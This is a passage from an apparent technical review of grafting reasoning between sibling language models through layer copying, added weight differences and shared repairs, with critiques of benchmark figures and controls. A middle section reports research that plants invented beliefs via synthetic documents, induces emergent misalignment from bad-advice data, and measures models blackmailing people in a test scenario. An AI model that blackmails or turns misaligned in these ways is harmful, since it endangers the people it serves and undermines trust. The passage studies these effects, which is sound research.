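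Lee and colleagues found a similar case in UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with further training in medicine. Copying UltraMedical's layers 13–18 into the instruct model raised accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the difference between the two models. Yet UltraMedical did not depend on its own versions of these layers. When the team replaced them with the instruct model's, its accuracy went from 73.0% to 73.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

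Lee and colleagues did not report the reverse swap for any of the thinking models. The OLMo results suggest that it might turn out the same way, since layers 8–14 and layers 22–28 do not overlap and each set improved the host. A loss in reasoning would support a claim about location only if it were larger than the loss in other abilities and larger than the loss from replacing the same number of layers elsewhere. Damaging the first few layers, for example, ruins nearly everything a model does, including its reasoning, because all later layers depend on them.

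A partial graft is evidence for the selection account only if the copied part doesn't contain the skill itself. None of these experiments meets that condition, because copying whole layers or all the routed experts transfers any new computations along with anything that activates existing ones. The Qwen and Llama grafts improved almost exclusively on AIME problems that the donor could solve and the host could not. This could mean that a specific skill was transferred, but problems that one model solves also tend to be easier for other models. Lee and colleagues found that the donor's own record on each problem predicted the gains no more consistently than the records of the five unrelated donors. The grafts may therefore have helped mainly with problems that the host was already close to solving.

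## Adding a weight difference to a sibling model

Adding a weight difference to a host model shifts its existing weights, whereas copying a layer into the host replaces that layer. In November 2025, Horoi and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from those of the reasoning model Nemotron-Nano. They added the whole difference to Tülu 3 at full strength, with no further training.

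### From Nemotron-Nano to Tülu 3

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over eight runs with different random seeds. The aligned graft adds a step, described below, that first lines up the weights of the two instruct models.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tülu 3 (host) | Graft | Aligned graft | Nemotron-Nano (donor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 45.9 | 39.6 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
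| Minerva-MATH | 21.9 | 15.4 | 42.3 | 42.5 | 53.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 14.1 | 16.1 | 58.8 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 28.8 | 24.7 | 87.2 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 55.9 | 61.2 | 58.4 |
| TheoremQA | 23.9 | 23.6 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| Reported average | 30.8 | 29.3 | 63.3 | 64.4 | 69.7 |

The graft raised the reported average from 29.3% to 63.3%, closing 84% of the gap between host and donor. This 34-point gain is far larger than the few points Lee and colleagues got from copying selected layers.

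The reported averages don't match the six rows above them. The means of those rows are 20.7% for Tülu 3, 62.8% for the graft, 64.0% for the aligned graft and 68.5% for the donor. A seventh benchmark, included in the averages but missing from the table, would explain the discrepancy. If so, Tülu 3 scored about 81% on it and the graft about 67%, which means grafting made Tülu 3 worse on that test. Either way, the gain on hard mathematics is too large to doubt.

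### Lining up the weights first

Before adding the difference, Horoi and colleagues used three kinds of rearrangement to match Tülu 3 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as closely as possible, so that the difference would more likely be added to the right weights.

The first reorders neurons in the feed-forward layers. Each layer has three matrices, usually called gate (G), up (U) and down (D). The method looks for the reordering P that minimizes

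‖G₁ − PG₂‖² + ‖U₁ − PU₂‖² + ‖D₁ − D₂Pᵀ‖²

where 1 marks the instruct model and 2 marks Tülu 3. This is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly.

The second rearrangement rotates the internal coordinates of the attention layers. In these models, several query heads share one key head, so all of them need the same rotation R. The best R minimizes the total squared distance between the instruct model's query and key matrices and the rotated Tülu matrices. To find it, one computes

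M = Σ Q₁Q₂ᵀ + K₁K₂ᵀ

where the sum runs over the query heads in the group, factors M into UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition, and sets R = UVᵀ. A second rotation does the same for the value and output matrices. The third rearrangement multiplies the queries by a number α and divides the keys by it, choosing α to bring the two models' matrices closest together.

One version of the method compares the models' weights, and the other compares their activations on a set of prompts. Weight-based alignment raised the average from 63.3% to 64.4%, and activation-based alignment raised it to 63.8%. In the weight-based version, the best reordering always left every neuron in place. Rotation accounted for most of the benefit. An activation-based version with rotation alone reached 64.5%, compared with 63.6% for scaling alone.

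Even this small gain is uncertain. Nearly all of it came from AMC and AIME, while OlympiadBench fell by 1.3 points. The 5.3-point rise on AIME is fewer than two of its 30 problems. Using eight runs reduces sampling noise, but every run uses the same problems. The aligned graft's lead over the donor on AIME is about as large as would be expected by chance, given the standard errors.

The query and key rotation may also alter Tülu 3 slightly. Llama models encode word order by rotating each query and key by angles that depend on its position in the text, and an arbitrary rotation before that step generally changes the result. A score for the aligned Tülu 3 without the graft would show whether this matters, but the paper doesn't report one.

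The plain graft worked nearly as well as the aligned one, so the weights of Tülu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct must still have been arranged in much the same way after separate post-training. This is good evidence that the models met one condition for a successful graft. It doesn't show where the reasoning came from, because a matching arrangement would help whether the graft activated an inherited skill or installed a new one.

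### The same sum, starting from the donor

Addition works in any order, so the graft has a second description:

θ_Tülu + (θ_Nemotron − θ_Instruct) = θ_Nemotron + (θ_Tülu − θ_Instruct)

Adding a reasoning difference to Tülu 3 produces exactly the same weights as adding the difference between two instruct models to Nemotron-Nano. The experiment may therefore have given Tülu 3 the ability to reason, or it may have slightly changed Nemotron-Nano, which could already reason.

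Which description is more apt depends partly on how far the graft is from each model. Its distance from Tülu 3 is ‖θ_Nemotron − θ_Instruct‖, and its distance from Nemotron-Nano is ‖θ_Tülu − θ_Instruct‖. Suppose the first distance is 10 and the second is 2. The graft is then close to Nemotron-Nano, and its high scores show mainly that Nemotron-Nano still performs well after a small change. If the distances are 2 and 10, a small change to Tülu 3 has produced the high scores while leaving it far from Nemotron-Nano, which would be a much more interesting result. Horoi and colleagues report neither distance. Tülu 3 and the instruct model each went through full post-training after they separated, so the second distance may not be small.

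Distances alone would not settle the matter, because two changes of equal size can affect a model's behaviour very differently. A useful control would be to add random noise to Nemotron-Nano, matched layer by layer to the size of θ_Tülu − θ_Instruct. If the noisy model also averaged about 63%, we could learn little about Tülu 3 from the graft's score. Adding the reasoning difference to the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B would also be informative, because it would test whether the difference works in a host without any instruction training.

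To find out what Tülu 3 retains after the weight difference is added, one would also need to check for traits that the other two models lack, such as its typical phrasing, the requests it refuses, facts found only in its training data, or its answer when asked who built it. The paper's other benchmarks partly test this. The team ran each of them once, always choosing the most probable next token.

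| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tülu 3 | Graft | Activation-aligned graft | Nemotron-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 79.3 | 83.5 | 59.7 | 80.1 | 79.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.4 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 12.5 | 31.9 |
| GPQA | 32.7 | 29.5 | 27.4 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| MuSR | 37.8 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 40.7 | 33.9 |
| BBH | 48.5 | 48.0 | 41.3 | 35.0 | 46.0 |

Performance on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, is the best candidate for a trait the graft kept from its host, Tülu 3. Tülu 3 scores nine points higher than the donor, and the graft scores between them. However, the graft scores almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so this is weak evidence that anything specific to Tülu 3 survived.

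The graft's weaker instruction following suggests that it is more than a lightly altered donor. Its IFEval score is 19 points below Nemotron-Nano's and 24 below Tülu 3's. Replacing one instruct model's training with the other's evidently disrupts something the donor relied on. Activation-based alignment repaired the IFEval score but lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, to 12.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. A malformed reasoning block or answer could cause either drop, as may have happened on IFEval with the Qwen3 mixes. Reading the replies would show whether the graft had lost an ability or only failed to present its answer properly.

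### A vector from reinforcement learning

Nemotron-Nano learned mathematics by imitation, so its graft cannot show whether the effects of reinforcement learning transfer in the same way. *Reasoning Vectors* (September 2025) addresses this question with smaller models and easier problems. Zbeeb and colleagues subtracted the weights of their supervised Qwen2.5 model from those of their GRPO model and added the difference to Qwen2.5-Instruct, at both 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Accuracy is in percent, and "prompt" means the question began with "Think step by step".

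| Benchmark | 1.5B host | With vector | With vector and prompt | 7B host | With vector | With vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| HumanEval+ | 51.2 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| SciQ | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBenchHard | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

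The abstract claims gains of 4.9 points on GSM8K, 4.3 on HumanEval (a programming test) and 12.3 on BigBenchHard for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each figure compares a grafted model that received the prompt with a host that did not. The team did not test the host with the prompt, which might have helped it just as much. When neither model receives the prompt, the gains are 2.6, 2.2 and 10.2 points.

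Zbeeb and colleagues acknowledge that every result comes from a single run and that establishing significance would require repeated runs. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, a gain of 2.2 points is about four problems. The paper also reports two different GSM8K scores for the same 1.5-billion-parameter host, 45.1% in the main results and 45.7% in a robustness test, and two for the graft with the prompt, 50.0% and 49.4%. The model was supposed to choose the most probable token each time, so repeated tests should agree almost exactly. Instead, each pair differs by 0.6 points, which is sizeable compared with the 2.6-point gain.

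The baselines look low, too. Han Wu and colleagues tested two other Qwen models with 1.5 billion weights, both with more mathematical training, and each solved about 76% of GSM8K. The two instruct models' baselines were 45.1% and 55.3%, which could be checked against Qwen's published scores. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the 1.5-billion-weight host scored 25.6%, about what guessing among four options would give. It scored only 6.7% on BigBenchHard. Guessing on the three multiple-choice tasks in that set and failing the other two would give about 11%, so the scoring program probably could not parse many of its answers.

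If so, the paper's largest gain may come mostly from better formatting. Zbeeb and colleagues observe that the grafted model's output is more structured and more consistently formatted. A vector that makes a model state its answer clearly would raise scores on arithmetic, code and logic even if it didn't improve the model's general reasoning.

The label on the GSM8K baseline adds to the confusion. The description of the experiments says that 45.1% belongs to the official instruct model, but a later table calls the same score the "SFT Baseline", meaning a model trained with supervision. The arithmetic rules out one interpretation. If the host were the supervised donor, adding the vector would give

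θ_SFT + (θ_GRPO − θ_SFT) = θ_GRPO

and the result would be the GRPO donor itself. With the same prompt, the donor scored 46.8% and the graft 50.0%, so they are presumably different models. The host must then be the instruct model, and either the later label is a mistake or the reported gain compares a grafted instruct model with an ungrafted model of another kind.

The graft outperforms its own donor, and at least some of its ability probably comes from its host. Rearranging the sum shows that the graft is also the GRPO donor with Qwen's broad instruction training in place of narrow supervised training on GSM8K. On HumanEval, the host already scored higher than the donor (54.9% against 51.8%), and the graft reached 57.1%.

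### Subtracting and scaling the vector

The team also subtracted the vector from the 1.5-billion-parameter host, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 33.4%, 11.7 points below the baseline. Adding the vector without the prompt raised accuracy by only 2.6 points, although the team describes the effects of adding and subtracting as symmetric. The subtraction test included the prompt and its baseline did not, so the 11.7-point drop can't be attributed to subtraction alone.

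A drop after subtraction does not show that the vector carries reasoning, because a large enough change to a model's weights in almost any direction can damage it. Ilharco and colleagues controlled for this in their toxicity experiment by also trying a random change of the same size. The same control would show how much of the drop here is ordinary damage, as would tests of fluency and simple knowledge after subtraction.

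The team scaled the vector by α values of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. GSM8K accuracy was 47.2% at 0.5, 50.0% at 1 and 48.1% at 1.5, and it apparently fell further at 2. The best result came at full strength (α = 1), which suggests that the vector suits the model it was added to reasonably well. However, half the vector with the prompt scored lower than the full vector without it (47.7%), and the three scores for α from 0.5 to 1.5 are within a few points of one another.

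Results on three altered versions of GSM8K gave more consistent support. One version used larger numbers and more steps, another inserted irrelevant digits and typing errors, and the third shuffled the sentences in each problem. The vector alone raised accuracy by 2.6 to 3.7 points on these versions. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain the gains, but clearer formatting could, since it would help on all three.

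The paper ends with two sample solutions, offered as illustrations rather than evidence. In a problem about fellowship applicants, the model with the vector subtracted answers 23 and the grafted model answers 294, which the paper presents as correct. The grafted model takes one ninth of 360 as the number invited from those who failed the second stage, but by its own working only 240 failed, and the problem as printed doesn't mention one ninth.

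### Training the base and updating the thinking model

The grafts so far add the weight difference from reasoning training to a host model. One can also make a change to the base model and add it to a post-trained version. If the change still works there, post-training must have left the relevant parts of the base model largely unchanged.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tried this in October 2026 with invented beliefs. They trained base models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company reports, that present made-up facts or describe a particular behaviour. Training produced a low-rank adapter, a compact set of numbers that expands into an update Δ for the full weights. They then added Δ to the post-trained model:

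θ_post + Δ = (θ_base + Δ) + (θ_post − θ_base)

When θ_post is a thinking model, the right-hand side adds the whole post-training difference, including reasoning, to an edited base. But as with Tülu 3, when Δ is small the result is only a slightly altered thinking model, so it would not be surprising if its reasoning stayed intact.

The most relevant test used OLMo-3-32B, whose Instruct and Think branches start from the same checkpoint. The team trained one adapter at that checkpoint and others at later stages of each branch, all on documents about an AI system that favours animal welfare. The table compares the final model in each branch unchanged, with the early adapter added, and with an adapter trained directly on that model.

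| Measure | Instruct | Early adapter | Direct | Think | Early adapter | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the documents' invented entities as real (forced choice) | 24.4% | 48.3% | 92.6% | 45.3% | 73.7% | 88.6% |
| The same, judged from open answers | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Treats other made-up entities as real | 21.9% | 25.5% | 50.3% | 42.1% | 50.3% | 66.8% |
| GSM8K | 96.0% | 94.4% | 94.6% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
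| MMLU-Pro | 66.3% | 67.3% | 61.7% | 70.2% | 72.3% | 69.3% |

The early adapter did little harm. It barely changed the Think model's score on GSM8K, and the consistency of the model's preferences between pairs of items rose from 33.2 to 35.3 out of 100. Adapters trained at later stages of the Think branch lowered that consistency to between 18.0 and 21.6. On the Instruct branch, consistency rose from 61.3 to 63.4 with the early adapter and fell to between 31.9 and 44.2 with the later ones.

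But the early adapter also had less of its intended effect. In open answers, the Instruct model never treated the target entities as real, and the Think model did so only 10% of the time. The intended animal-welfare behaviour transferred better than belief in the entities. On a rubric for that behaviour, the early adapter scored 42.4 on Instruct and 51.0 on Think, compared with 57.0 and 55.1 for direct training. A weaker update would naturally cause less damage, and Nutter and colleagues note that stronger expression often comes with more harm.

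They checked this in a separate experiment that taught Qwen3-14B five false claims, including that Ed Sheeran won an Olympic sprint. They stopped direct training early, when its effect on belief matched the graft's. The grafted model still had an average capability score of 78.1%, compared with 66.3% for the directly trained model and 78.9% for the unmodified one. At least for these claims, training on the base therefore has an advantage that a weaker effect on belief can't explain.

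### Updates that need more strength

The effects of training on bad advice transferred much less easily. Nutter and colleagues used conversations containing bad medical or risky financial advice. Earlier researchers had found that such narrow training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When Nutter and colleagues trained the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B directly, it gave misaligned answers 15.0% of the time with the medical data and 17.0% with the financial data. When they trained an adapter on the base model and added it to the post-trained version at normal strength, the rates were 0.13% and 0%.

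The effect appeared only when they scaled up the adapter by a factor α. The medical version reached 15.8% at α = 3 and the financial version reached 12.2% at α = 2.5, both with mostly coherent answers. On the financial data, the base-trained adapter was slightly larger than the directly trained one, so small size does not explain why it needed scaling. The team suggests that the extra strength compensates for the mismatch between the weights they trained the adapter on and the weights they added it to.

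This result calls for caution with reasoning grafts, because reasoning traces also consist of a user's question and an assistant's reply, which makes them more like these conversations than like news articles. An update could transfer a skill to a post-trained host even if the skill doesn't appear at α = 1. A reasoning graft that fails at that strength should therefore be tested at higher ones before anyone concludes that the host cannot use it.

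### Does adding the change match training with it?

Adding a weight difference to a sibling model assumes that post-training makes the same weight changes whatever model it starts from. In practice, those changes depend on the starting model, and post-training may undo or reinforce an earlier edit. Nutter and colleagues tested this by editing the Qwen3-14B base model and then instruction-tuning it on 200,000 examples. For comparison, they instruction-tuned a control model without the edit and then added the edit's weight difference to it.

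The two procedures gave different models. On GSM8K, the control scored 81.8%, the model edited before instruction tuning 91.8%, and the graft 64.5%. Training the finished control directly on the documents lowered its score to 2.5%. The graft showed stronger animal-welfare behaviour, scoring 72.4 on the rubric against 45.9 for the model edited before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning apparently weakened the edit and repaired some of its side effects, which simply adding the weight difference cannot do.

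A larger experiment used versions of the 120-billion-weight Nemotron Super whose base had received extra training on documents about good conduct. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, the extra training cut the blackmail rate from 19% to zero before supervised fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the rate was 31.5%, close to the control's 37%. Adding the weight difference from the extra training to the already fine-tuned control lowered its rate from 37% to 1.2%. This preserved an effect that fine-tuning had mostly erased, which may be useful in practice, but it makes the method a poor way to predict the result of doing the extra training before fine-tuning.

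For reasoning models, a weight difference measured on one base only approximates what the same training would do to another. A successful graft shows that the weight change works in the host model, but not that training the host would have led to the same weights or behaviour.

### Reusing a repair

Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues applied the same idea to shrinking models in *Thinking at the Right Size* (August 2026). They removed nearly every other layer from a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which left 2.7 billion weights and badly damaged the network. They then repaired it by distillation, training the smaller model (the student) to match the original's output probabilities and internal activations as well as to predict the text. The training data was a billion tokens, half general text and half worked mathematics.

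They did the repair once, on the base model, and recorded how it changed the weights:

Δ = θ_repaired base student − θ_damaged base student

They added this Δ to damaged students made from the Instruct, Thinking and hybrid versions of Qwen3-4B. They could also build models of every size between the student and the full network by putting some of the removed layers back. Rearranging the sum shows that the repaired thinking student equals the repaired base student plus the changes post-training made to the remaining layers. The reasoning difference therefore has to work in a network with half its layers missing, on top of a repair it was never trained with.

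Across the range of sizes, the shared repair gave about the same accuracy on mathematics as a separate repair for each version. It did slightly worse on instruction following and general knowledge, especially in thinking models. Zhou and colleagues trace much of the loss in instruction following to malformed reasoning tags, because the base student had not seen reasoning tags during its repair. Shared repairs were less reliable in OLMo and Llama models.

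The overall curves don't show how weak the smallest models are at mathematics. With the usual training objective, students that received the shared repair failed almost completely at mathematics until the researchers had restored enough layers to reach about 3.3 billion weights. Those layers come unchanged from the post-trained model, so they contribute some of its skill themselves. When the researchers stopped requiring the student to match the original's activations during the mathematics phase, the smallest models did much better on mathematics, though results on the other tests generally fell. The choice of repair therefore strongly affects whether the remaining reasoning difference can work with it.

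The result is also harder to interpret because the repair was trained partly on mathematics, so the restored ability may come partly from Δ and partly from the post-trained layers. A repair trained only on general text transferred about as well as a separate repair of the same kind, but both gave weak results on reasoning and generation. A repair trained only on mathematics transferred well to the Instruct version and poorly to the other Qwen versions.

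Repairs made on the Instruct or Thinking student also worked on the other students, including the base, and the one from the Thinking student matched repairs made separately for each student on every kind of test. The repair seems to depend on organization that the whole family shares.

### Cosine similarity as a sign of success

Zhou and colleagues studied when a shared repair works by comparing the base repair with the one each version would have learned by itself. The table compares the size and direction of the two changes.

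| Post-trained version | Ratio of sizes | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (hybrid) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B (hybrid) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The order roughly matches how reliably the repairs transferred. The instruct and hybrid versions did best, then the thinking versions, and Llama did worst. These are similarities between two changes in weights, so they are far more informative than the value above 0.99 that Yang and colleagues found between two whole models. Unrelated changes to billions of weights would have a similarity very close to zero, so even 0.30 is a substantial overlap.

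It is still a long way from the same change. If two changes have equal size and cosine similarity c, the distance between them, as a fraction of that size, is

√(2(1 − c))

This is about 0.71 at c = 0.75, 0.93 at 0.57 and 1.18 at 0.30. A value above 1 means that adding the base repair leaves the student further from its own properly repaired weights than adding nothing would. The break-even point is c = 0.5, and Llama's c is below that. Its students still benefited somewhat, so the distance between weights is an imperfect guide to function. Scaling down the base repair might also suit Llama better, because when the two repairs are equal in size, multiplying the base repair by c brings the student closest to its properly repaired weights.

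The lower values for thinking models could reflect differences in the repair data as well as how deeply reasoning training changes a network. The thinking students learned their own repairs from examples with long reasoning, while the base repair they received was learned from examples without it. That difference would lower the similarity even if thinking and non-thinking models were equally close to the base. Repairing every student with identical data would separate the two causes.

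The measure is also hard to use as a forecast, because calculating it requires running the separate repair that sharing was supposed to avoid. Zhou and colleagues present the pattern as a correlation, based on seven models from three families. The pattern may not extend to other kinds of graft. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the lowest value in the table, yet the reasoning difference measured from that model worked well in Tülu 3.

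### How much of the base survives post-training?

Post-training left enough of the base model intact for weight changes to remain useful across versions. In the Llama family, no neurons needed reordering between two separately post-trained models. In OLMo, an adapter made before post-training still influenced behaviour after supervised training, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues interpolated between base and post-trained models, with and without layers removed, and found no sharp loss barrier.

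Nutter and colleagues suggest that the knowledge they added is "largely orthogonal" to what post-training changes. They infer this from the models' behaviour. Orthogonality between the weight changes themselves would mean little, because two unrelated changes to so many weights are almost always close to orthogonal. Such changes can still interfere if both affect the same computation, and the emergent misalignment and blackmail results show that the interaction can be strong.

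The selection account requires the base to survive training, since a thinking model can only use inherited abilities that are still there. Its survival is also consistent with the new-structure account, because training could add new computations while leaving most of the old ones in place. The experiments show that the versions share a compatible organization, which could support both inherited and new skills.

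Reverse grafts could test the two accounts more directly if researchers used them to remove an ability. Researchers would train the base model to lose one component of reasoning, such as noticing an arithmetic error, while preserving ordinary language and knowledge, then add the resulting weight update to the thinking model at several strengths. If the thinking model depends on the inherited component, it should lose the same ability and solve fewer problems that require it. If it has developed a separate mechanism, it should keep some of that ability. Adding a random update of equal size would show how much of the loss was general damage, and repeating the test on an instruct model would show whether the update still worked after post-training.

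## Size, density and direction of the weight difference

Researchers can also measure a weight difference without running a mixed or grafted model. Some measurements seem to support the selection account, because reinforcement learning appears to leave most weights unchanged. Others show a large change spread across the network. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which weights researchers subtracted and how they counted changes.

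### Measuring a change to a matrix

A language model stores most of its weights in matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). Change S adds 0.1 to the two weights on the diagonal, and change D adds 0.1 to all four weights.

| Measure | Change S | Change D |
|---|---|---|
| Relative norm, ‖Δ‖ / ‖W‖ | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Share of weights changed | 50% | 100% |
| Singular values | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0 |
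| Rank | 2 | 1 |

The singular values of a weight change measure how strongly it acts along different input directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The sparse change S acts equally strongly in every direction, so it has full rank. The dense change D acts only along (1, 1) and has no effect on the input (1, −1), so its rank is 1. The number of weights that change therefore doesn't determine the rank of the change.

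Rank treats weak and strong directions alike. Stable rank gives more weight to the strong ones:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. A change with singular values 0.2 and 0.02 has rank 2 but a stable rank of only 1.01.

The cosine between two changes is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their norms. For S and D, it is 0.02 / (0.141 × 0.2), or about 0.71.

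### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, which it defines broadly to include DPO. A weight counted as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By that rule, 68.5% to 96.0% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread across nearly all the matrices in every layer.

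The most relevant case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the V3 base model. Training left 86.0% of the weights unchanged, but the other 14% is still about 94 billion weights.

The tolerance makes a large difference for some models. At a tolerance of 0.00000001, the share of weights counted as unchanged drops from 96.0% to 71.8% for one model and from 80.8% to 52.5% for a mathematics model. The share hardly changes for DeepSeek's mathematics model.

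Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that the original run had left unchanged. In the run that used PRIME, a reinforcement-learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, the restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH500 and the original 69.8%. Updating a minority of the weights was therefore enough to reach the original model's score, although identifying those weights had required a full run.

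The two PRIME models also agreed on 90.5% of their weights, but that figure includes the frozen weights, which match automatically. If 77% of the weights were frozen, the same share that is unchanged in the released PRIME model, the two models agreed on only about 59% of the rest.

The number of weights that change seems to depend more on the source of the training data than on the algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct replies left about 90% of weights unchanged, while DPO on replies unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Distillation from a stronger teacher should therefore change most of the weights.

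### How rounding hides small changes

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000001, common in reinforcement learning, one training step typically moves a weight by no more than about that amount. The stored value would change only after about 60 steps in the same direction.

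Many training programs keep a second, more precise copy of the weights, in which these small steps add up. The bfloat16 copy, which generates the replies, then lags behind. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bfloat16 weights change at each step, and that this copy reflects the optimizer's state from 50 to 150 steps earlier.

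Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether rounding causes the sparsity by repeating their training in 32-bit precision. The sparsity disappeared, and performance was identical. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found the same effect in other kinds of fine-tuning. In early runs that kept the weights in bfloat16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded those runs and switched to 32-bit weights, nearly all of which changed.

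*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main influence on update sparsity. It also notes that reinforcement learning typically needs lower rates than supervised fine-tuning, so some of the difference in sparsity between the two methods may come from their usual learning rates. The optimizer also affects sparsity. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), plain stochastic gradient descent gave competitive results with far sparser updates than AdamW, the usual choice.

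Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but argue that it also reveals a real tendency for reinforcement learning to change certain weights. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms. For the query weights in one layer, the average overlap between two runs' sets of changed weights (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues propose that the structure left by pre-training steers reinforcement learning away from each matrix's most influential weights.

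Rounding could also explain part of this pattern. Bfloat16 values are closer together near zero, so an update to a small weight is more likely to survive rounding, and all five runs started with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the visible changes were more common among small weights. When they rotated a layer's weights without altering what it computed, the overlap fell to chance, but rotation also changes which weights are small, so this result doesn't rule out rounding. Measuring the overlap in 32-bit copies would be a better test.

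### Does the choice of subtraction explain the dense Qwen3 difference?

Lan and colleagues found that the weight difference between the Qwen3 Instruct and Thinking models is dense, and that deleting a random half of it ruined the model. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that reinforcement learning makes sparse changes, because the two results come from comparing different pairs of checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues measured several training stages separately and counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical.

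| Before | After | Training in between | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B base | UniReason-14B-think-SFT | Supervised | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B base | UniReason-14B-RL | Reinforcement learning | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL-v2 | Reinforcement learning, over 3,000 steps | 36.3% |
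| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | Reinforcement learning | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | Reinforcement learning | 91.7% |

Klear-Reasoner shows how both findings can be true of one model. Its supervised stage changed 99.4% of the weights, so subtracting the base model from the finished model would give a dense difference. The last stage then changed fewer than a third of the weights, and the difference is sparse if the supervised checkpoint is subtracted instead.

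The models in the last two rows come from the same family as Lan and colleagues' pairs and have the same sizes. Reinforcement learning changed their weights sparsely, so neither Qwen3's architecture nor its size forces a dense difference. Subtracting Instruct from Thinking gives a result that reflects everything that differed in the two models' training, so a dense stage on either side would be enough to make it dense. The choice of which models to subtract probably explains most of the conflict. Longer reinforcement learning may explain some of the rest, since NV-ProRL-v2 kept only 36.3% of its weights unchanged. Settling the question would require checkpoints from between Qwen's training stages.

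### High rank, but a few strong directions

Mukherjee and colleagues report that the weight changes from reinforcement learning have 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. Shenfeld and colleagues found full rank with every training method they tried. Full rank is weak evidence that a change is complex, because almost any irregular scatter of small changes, including rounding errors, has full rank.

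Altaf gives such figures a baseline by applying the same measures to random matrices. One supervised update to Qwen2.5-0.5B had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of random noise, and its strongest direction held 4.2% of the total squared change, against 0.6% for noise. The update looked almost random only when counting the singular values at least a hundredth as large as the biggest, which made up 97% of the total, against 99.6% for noise.

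A concentrated update doesn't mean that training has activated an existing skill. Altaf also trained the model on Wikipedia articles with their words in random order, which produced the most concentrated update, with 9.0% of the squared change in the strongest direction. DPO produced an update of nearly the same shape whether its preference labels were real or half had been swapped at random. These models are small and had no long-form reasoning training, but anyone claiming that low rank is special to reasoning would need similar controls.

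Subtracting the wrong base model can also produce a plausible weight difference. The supervised checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B has a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base, so the two are unrelated. Altaf found the apparent true parent among the developers' other published checkpoints. The difference from the wrong base had a stable rank of 0.077 of the maximum, almost the same as the 0.080 for the difference from the apparent parent.

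### Training with a low-rank change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the rank from the start. It freezes a matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-1 change to it has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix. A rank-1 change can still alter every weight in W, as change D does.

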